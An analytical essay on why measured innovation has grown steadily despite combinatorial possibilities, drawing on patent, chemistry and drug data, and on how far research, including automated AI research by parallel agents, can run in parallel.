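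With unlimited effort and a week for each step, chemists could remake all the peripheral compounds in seven weeks. But the seven steps understate how many discoveries had to come first. In a simple reaction network, as in the network models of discovery, a compound can appear to be one step from acetic anhydride even if its other ingredient takes six steps to make. The count also leaves out the work of discovering the core compounds, catalysts and instruments. Buchwald–Hartwig coupling, now among the ten most popular types of reaction, dates only from the 1990s. A compound that chemists can make only with this reaction may now be one step from two common starting materials, but even with unlimited effort they could not have made it before someone discovered the reaction.

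## Why measured innovation grows steadily

Chemists' yearly output of new compounds grew by about 4.4% a year for two centuries, and US patents grew at a similar pace, averaging about 3.7% a year. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Patent Office issued about 500 patents a year in the 1840s and 350,000 a year by the 2020s. But possible combinations multiply much faster than components, so if inventors tried whatever combinations existed, recorded innovation should have accelerated far more than it did.

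### New combinations of old codes

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) measured recombination in US patents from 1790 to 2010. It treats the roughly 161,000 technology codes that examiners assign to patents as components. If one patent has codes A and B, a later patent with the same two codes adds no new combination. A patent with codes C, D and E, none used before, adds one new combination and three new components.

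Patents, codes and combinations all grew exponentially until about 1870, after which new codes became rare. Patents had already used about 150,000 codes by the late nineteenth century, although more than half of all US patents date from after 1980. But new combinations kept appearing at about 0.6 per patent throughout the two centuries, while about 40% of patents reused an earlier combination.

The slowdown in new codes may be exaggerated, because when examiners create a code they also apply it to older patents that fit. Codes are also broad categories, and an invention can become a component of later ones without getting its own code, so the slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that fewer new components are appearing.

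Inventors have not run out of combinations. The 161,000 codes form about 13 billion pairs. Even if each of the 11 million US patents issued by 2023 stood for a different pair, they would cover less than a thousandth of the total.

But the new combinations may be less novel than they used to be. Clancy (2018) found in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009* that patents have made fewer novel connections between technologies since the 1950s. This decline is compatible with a constant rate of 0.6 new combinations per patent. If earlier patents have joined A with B, B with C and A with C, the first patent with all three codes is a new combination but makes no new connection. Patents also carry more codes now, which makes an exact repeat less likely. Nearly half of patents had only one code in the nineteenth century, compared with about 12% now.

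In Clancy's account, researchers learn from successful combinations which components work well together, then use up a field's good ideas unless someone finds new connections. The estimates fit this account, and the number of later patent applications each patent led to has trended downward since the 1940s.

### Searching a small part of what is known

*Long-run patterns in the discovery of the adjacent possible* (Taalbi, 2022) studies products instead of patents. The data cover 3,086 innovations by 1,493 Swedish organisations between 1908 and 2016, collected from articles in two engineering journals. The number of innovations an organisation made in a year was almost exactly proportional to the number it had made before, with an exponent of 0.997. On these estimates, an organisation's total grows by about 2% a year, so one with ten past innovations makes a new one about every five years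 and one with 100 makes about two a year.

This doesn't show that past innovations cause new ones, since a firm with a large laboratory probably has many of both. The exponent is also less certain than it looks. When Taalbi averaged over organisations with the same number of past innovations, the exponent fell to 0.65. It rose to 0.86 after adjusting for search habits, and to 1.02 after adjusting for age as well.

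New types of product followed Heaps' law with an exponent of 0.587, so an organisation had typically made about four types after ten innovations and 15 after 100. Taalbi's equations imply that if organisations could try every pair of types they knew, one with twice as many past innovations as another would innovate three times as fast. Its lead would grow until it made nearly all the innovations, which did not happen in Sweden.

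Taalbi therefore assumes that organisations search only a window of what they know, because absorbing and testing more would cost too much. Suppose a firm works with ten types of product. If it drops one and adds two in a period, its window grows by 10%. If it keeps dropping and adding types in the same proportions on average, the window keeps growing by 10% each period, and innovation grows exponentially.

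This result depends heavily on the window growing by a constant percentage, which Taalbi assumes. If the window stayed the same size, an organisation with twice as many past innovations would innovate only about a third faster, and its percentage growth would fade. The model is therefore better at explaining why growth is not explosive than why it is exponential.

Some evidence supports the window itself. Among organisations with few past innovations, the rate of innovation rose more than in proportion to experience, with an exponent of about 1.5. Trying every pair would give an exponent of 1.59, so these organisations may have been able to search nearly everything they knew. Firms also tended to move into products close to those they had made before, though less regularly when the type of product was entirely new to them. Shipbuilders and paper producers, hit hard by the oil crisis of the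 1970s, had fewer such routes into new products than steel and radio producers.

### Drugs without recombination

The same puzzle appears in a single market, anti-allergic drugs, which Teng broke down into functional groups. An average drug has about five groups, and the 1,044 groups in the data can form about 10 trillion sets of five. Yet firms patented only about 650 drugs a year between 1990 and 2010, with no upward trend.

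New combinations of known groups made up 79% of the drugs overall. Their share rose from 68% in 1990 to 82% in 2010, while the share of drugs with a new group fell from 20% to 8%. Part of this shift may come from the database, which covers drugs before 1985 poorly, so some old groups probably count as new in the early 1990s. The 79% also includes combinations that were new only to the firm that made them. Counting only combinations that were new to the whole market reduces the figure to 65%.

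Teng then built a model in which knowing more groups makes it easier both to find new groups and to recombine old ones. With the fitted values, a firm that knows twice as many groups recombines them 2.7 times as fast but finds new ones less than twice as fast. Firms also stop using groups, at an estimated rate of 15% a year. In the model, this loss eventually outweighs what any one firm discovers, which limits the firm's growth.

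Without recombination, growth in the model falls by 80% at first and to zero in the long run. Firms can then make new drugs only by finding groups, and the model assumes that as more groups become known, firms increasingly find ones that another firm already has. The fall to zero depends on this assumption. The data support it, since the number of new groups declines, but they cover only one kind of drug over two decades.

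### Inventors moving further apart

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for a patent on the telephone. Competing claims like these used to be more common. Between 1864 and 1901, about 2.7% of US patents went through an interference, a proceeding to decide which of two independent applicants had the right to the same invention. Ganguli and colleagues found that the rate had fallen to 0.05% by 1998–2014. Changes in patent law and better drafting of claims may explain some of the fall, but the rate kept falling for over a century under several sets of rules.

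Ganguli and colleagues also used a language model to compare the claims of patents issued in the same year, and found that average similarity fell by about 1.5 standard deviations between 1836 and 1980. The result depends on the method, since a simpler comparison of the words in the patents shows a rise of about the same size. But comparing words treats a nineteenth-century velocipede and a modern bicycle as unrelated if their patents share no vocabulary. The language model was better at recognising applications that examiners had judged to describe the same invention, and it agreed more closely with people's judgments of old patents.

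The trend is less clear in recent decades. *Drivers of the decrease of patent similarities from 1976 to 2021* (2022) compared patents with the earlier patents they cite and found that, after adjusting for the time between them, similarity rose and fell rather than declining steadily. This hardly conflicts with the longer record, in which most of the decline came before 1980.

To explain the fall, Ganguli and colleagues place inventors around a circle that represents the range of possible inventions. Each inventor sells to nearby users, and an invention is worth less to users further away. The distance between neighbouring inventors settles at

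d = √(f/(τ − 1/(2γ))).

Here f is the cost of reaching the frontier of knowledge, τ is how quickly an invention loses value with distance, and γ is how expensive improvements are. If f quadruples, each inventor needs twice as much territory to cover their costs. Inventors learn less from each other as a result, because knowledge spreads less easily over longer distances.

Inventors can have less and less in common even as each combines technologies that are more closely related, because each may stay within their own field. Youn and colleagues found that among patents with several technology codes, the share whose codes all came from one broad class rose from about 30% after the Second World War to about 50% in recent years.

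US research spending rose about 14-fold between 1948 and 2015, while growth in total factor productivity fell from 2.1% to 0.7% a year. Ganguli and colleagues attribute roughly 40% of the long-run decline in research productivity to inventors spreading out. That figure depends on their model being right, and the regressions behind it use fewer than 70 observations from a period when much else changed.

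### Do the counts miss what matters?

Patent and product counts don't measure importance, so they could stay steady during an explosion of major inventions. Such an explosion should have raised productivity growth, but productivity growth slowed.

Counts could also hide a decline. Among Teng's drugs that reached clinical trials, the stock market valued patents on drugs with new groups about 63% more highly than patents on recombinations within a firm. Even so, the change in the mix of drugs between 1990 and 2010 would have lowered the average value by only about 5%. (This is a new calculation, which assumes that the mix changed in the same way among drugs that reached trials.)

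Taalbi's data include 54 of the 71 engineering innovations on one list of major Swedish inventions and 40 of the 49 on another, so the journals covered most of the important innovations. But these are a tiny part of the 3,086 innovations in the data, so the steady growth is mostly in less important ones.

In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to find 54,079 innovations in Wikipedia, dating from prehistory to 1999. Countries with more of these innovations per person also tended to have more patent applications per person between 1970 and 1999. Patents are therefore a reasonable guide to differences in innovation between countries, though not necessarily to changes over time.

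The Wikipedia record is also less steady than the patent totals. Innovations per person have risen substantially in the United States over the past two centuries, but in Britain they have stagnated since the first Industrial Revolution. Wikipedia's editors have their own interests, so the record is not a pure measure of importance either. But the contrast is hard to explain if the number of available components alone determines the pace of innovation, since British inventors could read about American inventions.

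### Telling the explanations apart

Five explanations could account for steady growth, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | Observation that would set it apart | Available so far |
|---|---|---|
| Limited testing capacity | Output follows research effort while the stock of components stays the same | Partly, from chemistry during the world wars |
| Thin-tailed values | In one field, the best result improves by ever smaller percentages as tests multiply | Only indirectly, from patents and economic growth |
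| Narrow search windows | An organisation innovates more when it searches more widely with the same staff | Only a correlation among Swedish organisations |
| More explorers, each with constant output | People enter a field after novelties appear in it | No, only a parallel rise in people and novelties |
| Loss | New combinations draw on a pool of usable components that has stopped growing | Only for firms in one drug market |

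Testing capacity is the explanation with the broadest support. It fits both the quick recovery of chemistry after the world wars and the fall in patent interferences, which became rare as patenting grew. Interferences would have been common if inventors had already tried nearly everything within reach and were all waiting for the same few new components. Inventors may have deliberately avoided each other's work, as Ganguli and colleagues suggest, but they could do so only because plenty within reach was still untried.

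In the gold-rush model, as in Weitzman's, output depends on the number of researchers, but they are drawn in by earlier novelties instead of growing income. Teng's market is a small counterexample to constant output per explorer. The number of active firms rose by more than a third between the early 1990s and the late 2000s, while the number of new drugs did not rise. However, firms are only a rough stand-in for researchers, and the new firms may have been small.

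It is hard to tell whether firms are limited by a narrow window, meaning they know of few components, or by their capacity to test combinations. Learning about more components helps a firm with a narrow window a lot, but does little for one that cannot test all the combinations it already has. Taalbi found that organisations that searched more widely innovated more, but the regressions do not include research staff or budgets, so these organisations may simply have been larger. Youn and colleagues show that inventors reuse combinations far more often than random search would, which could reflect either a narrow view or good judgment about what works.

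Thin tails concern the value of inventions, so they can explain why a rising number of patents has not made the economy grow faster, the pattern Jones tested, but they cannot explain steady growth in counts on their own. A direct test would need the value of every combination researchers tried in a field, including the failures, which patents and product lists mostly leave out.

Loss cannot be the general explanation, because chemistry has grown steadily without it. Its role in technology is uncertain. Youn and colleagues found that inventors had not used old codes more often than newer ones, despite having had longer to use them, which suggests that codes go out of use. But most patents are recent, so the earlier decades added few opportunities to use the old codes. When one of Teng's firms drops a functional group, other firms can still use it. Lee and colleagues conclude that progress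 in science depends on old ideas becoming obsolete, in which case faster loss could help.

The explanations also differ on what a tenfold increase in research effort would achieve. If testing capacity is the limit, output would rise about tenfold until researchers ran out of untried combinations. If narrow windows are the limit, output would rise by less, because many of the extra researchers would search the same places. If the tails are thin, ten times as many tests would raise the best result only slightly. If the pool of usable components has stopped growing, more effort would use up the untried combinations sooner, and further progress would require new components.

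## How much research can run in parallel

Extra researchers save time only if they have something useful to do while the others are still working. Computer scientists face the same problem when they divide a calculation among many processors. They can calculate the limit from the total *work* and the *depth*, the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. In a technology tree, the work is the tree's size plus all the failed combinations, and the depth is the dependency depth.

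*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku puzzles. People can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard one depends on others.

### Work and depth

Suppose a project needs 10,000 tests, each of which takes one team a month, and the longest chain of tests that must be done in order contains 12. P teams can finish at most P tests a month, so the project takes at least 10,000/P months. The chain alone takes at least 12 months. The project therefore takes at least the larger of these two times.

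The teams can get close enough to this limit to finish in at most 10,000/P + 12 months if no team sits idle while a test is ready to start. All the teams are busy in at most 10,000/P of those months. In every other month some team is idle, so every available test is already running. Each such month shortens the longest remaining chain by one test, so there are at most 12 of them.

| Teams | Months needed, at least | Months needed, at most |
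|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,012 |
| 100 | 100 | 112 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 12 |

One team would need 10,000 months, so the greatest possible speed-up is 10,000/12, or about 830. This is a case of Amdahl's law, a 1960s rule about computers with many processors. If a share s of the work has to happen one step at a time, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/s. Here s is 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

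Extra teams can also help with a chain whose steps often fail, because they can try several approaches to each step at once. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) gives an early model of how many approaches to try. The model was meant to help the US Air Force run competing projects in the early stages of development, when each project is still cheap.

Liu and colleagues note that a calculation can often take fewer successive steps if the number of operations done in parallel grows exponentially, much as an Avida population could skip steps only with vastly more copies. Like most specialists, Liu and colleagues assume that some problems have no efficient parallel solution. This assumption is about the hardest cases of each problem, so a particular research question may still have a shortcut, or an approximate answer may be good enough.

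### A million parts in twenty rounds

Combination by itself requires few successive rounds of work. If people join pieces two at a time, each round can at best halve the number of separate pieces. An object with a million parts therefore needs at least 20 rounds, which are enough to join up to 1,048,576 parts. If people add the parts one by one to a single growing object, they need 999,999 rounds.

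Both methods take 999,999 joins, but the slower one takes 50,000 times as many rounds. The faster method needs 500,000 teams in the first round and one in the last.

Half a million teams can start at once only if somebody also has a finished design, showing which parts belong together and what each has to do. Inventors usually don't have one. The engineers who made the oscillator by rearranging an amplifier needed to know how the amplifier behaved, which they could not have learned from a parts list. If each of the 20 levels needed three versions before one worked, and each version depended on the test of the previous one, the object would take 60 rounds to build.

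The time therefore depends mainly on how long a round takes and on what people must learn before they can design the next one. Simulation can replace some slow tests, but it also has steps that must run in order. Liu and colleagues argue that predicting how many interacting bodies will move generally means calculating their motion step by step, so a faster processor helps more than additional ones.

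### A ceiling on useful researchers

Most growth models do not limit how much research can run in parallel. In Charles Jones's equation for new components, a millionfold increase in researchers could double productivity in less than half an hour. The economist Phil Trammell objects to this feature in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), an essay for the research group Epoch AI. In his example, today's engineers cannot double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many join the team, because they have to find, make and test several rounds of improvements.

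The standard models allow for duplicated work, but in them a large enough increase in researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell instead proposes that the effective amount of research is either the research effort available or the amount that people can use at once with their current *parallelization technology*, whichever is smaller. This technology includes whatever helps researchers divide, coordinate and recombine their work, such as an accurate simulator of a factory or software that manages a team of AI agents.

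Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, so twice as many can run each time their efficiency doubles. Suppose also that ideas get harder to find, so that after each doubling the AI systems need 41% more research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. They start out improving at a rate that would double their efficiency in a year, with exactly as many AI researchers as their parallelization technology can use. How fast they improve after that depends on how quickly this maximum number of researchers grows.

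| Rise in the ceiling per doubling of efficiency | Result |
|---|---|
| 100% or more | blow-up after 2.9 years |
| 68% | blow-up after 5.8 years |
| 41% | efficiency keeps doubling every year |

These are new calculations. The rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. In the first, the ceiling keeps up with the number of researchers and makes no difference. In the second, it delays the explosion, and in the third, it prevents it. If the ceiling rose even more slowly, progress would slow down.

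Past growth rates are weak evidence of which case applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of parallelization technology. If so, the ceiling has seldom mattered, and its effects would hardly show up in the historical data that forecasters use. Trammell expects automated research to raise the ceiling sharply at first, since AI systems can share code and results without years of training. But copies of one system tend to share its biases, so a large team of copies may keep having the same ideas.

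The blow-ups in the table depend on continuous equations. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that a model with separate rounds blows up only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and their improvements add up to infinity. If the first round takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take four years. If no round can take less than a day, there is no blow-up, however large the improvements are. Growth can still be enormous without a blow-up. In Weitzman's model with free testing, a dozen rounds were enough to produce more ideas than there are atoms in the observable universe.

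### Fields that speed each other up

A field with strongly diminishing returns can still take part in explosive growth if it helps other fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this with an economy in which research and automation in each sector make research in other sectors more productive.

Suppose a 1% improvement in software eventually makes chips 0.8% better, and a 1% improvement in chips makes software 1.5% better. An initial 1% gain in software then leads to a further gain of 1.2%, then 1.44%, and growth accelerates. If chips improved by only 0.6% instead of 0.8%, the further gain in software would be 0.9%, and later gains would gradually fade. The model adds a second loop, familiar from Weitzman, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh diminishing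 returns.

Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which software research is fully automated and 5% of the tasks in other sectors are automated. The model reaches a singularity within six years. But Trammell writes that the models economists and AI forecasters have used do not include parallelization technology at all. If this model also omits it, the six-year result assumes no ceiling on how much research can run in parallel, and a slowly rising ceiling would delay the singularity or prevent it.

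### Tasks that machines cannot do

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows why the speed of automation matters so much. In that model, research consists of many tasks, and doing one of them very well only partly makes up for doing another badly. A parameter θ, which is always negative, sets the strength of the bottlenecks. With θ = −1, a laboratory with a fixed budget speeds up, compared with one that uses only people, by a factor of

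1/(1 − γ + γ/√C)².

Here γ is the share of tasks that AI can do, and C is how many times as much AI achieves per dollar as people do on those tasks. The table gives the speed-up for several values. (These are new calculations from Benjamin Jones's equations.)

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI 10 times as cost-effective | AI 100 times as cost-effective | AI free and unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
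| 90% | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 84 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

An infinitely good AI that can do only half of research tasks speeds up research less than an AI that is ten times better but can do 90% of them. With the strongest possible bottlenecks, research goes only as fast as its slowest task. If free and unlimited AI takes over 90% of tasks, the people who used to do them can all move to the remaining 10%. Research then speeds up tenfold, instead of a hundredfold.

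*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar result for an AI that improves itself while the number of human researchers stays the same. Even with unlimited computing power, growth in research capacity is limited by how fast the share of tasks that need humans shrinks. With θ = −1, halving that share at most quadruples capacity.

These bottlenecks differ from a serial constraint. In Benjamin Jones's model, tasks have no order and progress is proportional to the research budget, so a laboratory with ten times as much money to spend on people and machines goes ten times as fast. A laboratory with unlimited effort would therefore escape these bottlenecks, but it would still have to wait for each test that depends on an earlier one.

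People still do much of the work in AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers and engineers, and that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI.

### Shorter experiments

AI research has an unusual advantage because its discoveries can shorten its own experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether AI progress could keep accelerating without new chips once AI has fully automated AI research. It identifies two main obstacles. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months.

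Forethought argues that better algorithms ease both obstacles by reducing the computation needed. It estimates that the efficiency of training and running language models has doubled about every six months, though the studies behind this estimate vary widely. Epoch's estimate for training alone is eight months, with a range of five to 14. At Forethought's rate, if the whole gain went into shorter training, a run that takes 90 days now would take about 11 days after 18 months and about two hours after five years. Greater efficiency could also let the same chips run more experiments. Forethought finds that software has probably improved faster than the effort going into it has grown, and concludes that accelerating progress is plausible despite both obstacles.

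Developers have often used efficiency gains to train larger and more capable systems rather than to shorten training runs. A run also adjusts a model thousands of times in sequence, and a method that reduces the computation in each adjustment may leave the number of adjustments unchanged.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports an experiment in which two AI agents tried to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few sequential steps as possible. They could change some settings and the method of updating the model's weights, but not the model's design. After about 10,000 runs in two weeks, the better agent had reduced the number of steps by only 2%, from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. People had already worked hard on this benchmark, so the agents might have found larger improvements on a newer problem.

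Outside computing, the length of many tests depends on how fast a physical process runs, such as a crystal growing or a patient recovering. Researchers at Forethought have suggested that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. Suppose that century includes a chain of discoveries that takes all 100 years, five of which are waits that can't be shortened. To finish the chain in a decade, the other 95 years of work would have to fit into five, which means going 19 times as fast. If the fixed waits took ten years, the chain could not fit in the decade because they would leave no time for the other steps.

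### What happens when researchers add agents

Trammell suggests giving increasingly large populations of AI agents the same research problem and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Several teams ran similar experiments in 2026. The largest comparison is in *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study that gave agents six hours to rebuild large programs without seeing the original code. The agents chose their own tasks, shared findings and merged their work without a manager. The scores are the percentage of tests the finished programs passed.

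| Agents | Average for five programs | Pandoc, a document converter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

On pandoc, each doubling of the number of agents added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents, and about 1.4 points after that. A team of 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute checkpoint, 32 agents by the one-hour checkpoint and eight agents by the 90-minute checkpoint, so sixteen times as many agents took about a third of the time. The returns diminish quickly, but the experiment cannot show whether the agents were waiting for each other, duplicating work or reaching the hardest tests. Rebuilding a program whose behaviour is known also requires less discovery than research does.

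Larger teams use more computing, which could improve results even without cooperation. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, therefore gave a single agent as much text to write as a whole team. The team had a chief executive and up to eight specialists, all running on the same model. Across 12 benchmarks, teams and single agents got similar average scores, but the teams needed only about a third of the time. Nine agents were therefore about three times as fast as one. (The times are calculated from the length of the work, not measured with a clock.)

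Zarov and colleagues had trained their model to work in teams. When they put two other models into the same kind of team, each model's scores fell on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Training can apparently improve the ability to use many agents at once, as Trammell's account of parallelization technology implies.

How the agents share information also matters. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) tested teams of agents that made programs for graphics processors run faster. Agents that shared results and had specialised roles produced programs with running times 1.9% to 27.5% shorter than those from agents working independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% shorter than those from agents that shared results without roles. Because the second range reaches higher, sharing without roles must have been worse than not sharing in at least one case. Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups had a similar problem when everyone followed the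 same path.

In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did better than one on three of four tasks, by 21% in one case, but no better on the fourth, which was to improve the training of a small language model. Progress also levelled off as sessions grew longer, even when the agents could communicate. On one task, a team whose agents periodically dropped their old sessions did 15% better than parallel agents that kept them.

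A test by SkyPilot, which makes software for running computing jobs, was more favourable. One agent with 16 graphics processors improved a training program as much in eight hours as a simulated one-at-a-time search did in 72, a ninefold speed-up. For example, it tested six model sizes in one round instead of six. Because one agent planned all the experiments, it could avoid the repetition that separate agents risk. But SkyPilot had a commercial interest in the result and only simulated the slower search.

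Physical experiments can also run in parallel if there is enough equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each of several AI agents controlled its own robot and tested a different idea for training it. Adding agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a method that usually worked.

Some much larger runs have no reported smaller run to compare them with, so the time saved by using more agents is unknown. Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI used around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the run took four days and would have cost a customer several million dollars. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, they did about 110 years of work for one agent. However many successive steps the proof required beyond existing mathematics, the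 agents completed them in those four days.

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes another population of 10,000 agents, which compete for computing time through grant proposals. The agents' only instruction was to improve the training of language models. One of their laboratories reported a way to reach the same quality with about 30% less computing, but the laboratories that tested it disagree about whether it works.

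Measuring returns to spending would not show how far research can run in parallel. The evaluation group METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement in training NanoGPT, a small language model, costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. That figure does not show whether ten people could find ten improvements in the time it takes one person to find one. The paper behind Trammell's essay suggests looking at how past improvements to NanoGPT depend on each other. Researchers could have found them all at the same time if each one helps without the others, but they probably had to find them in order if later ones help only in combination with earlier ones.
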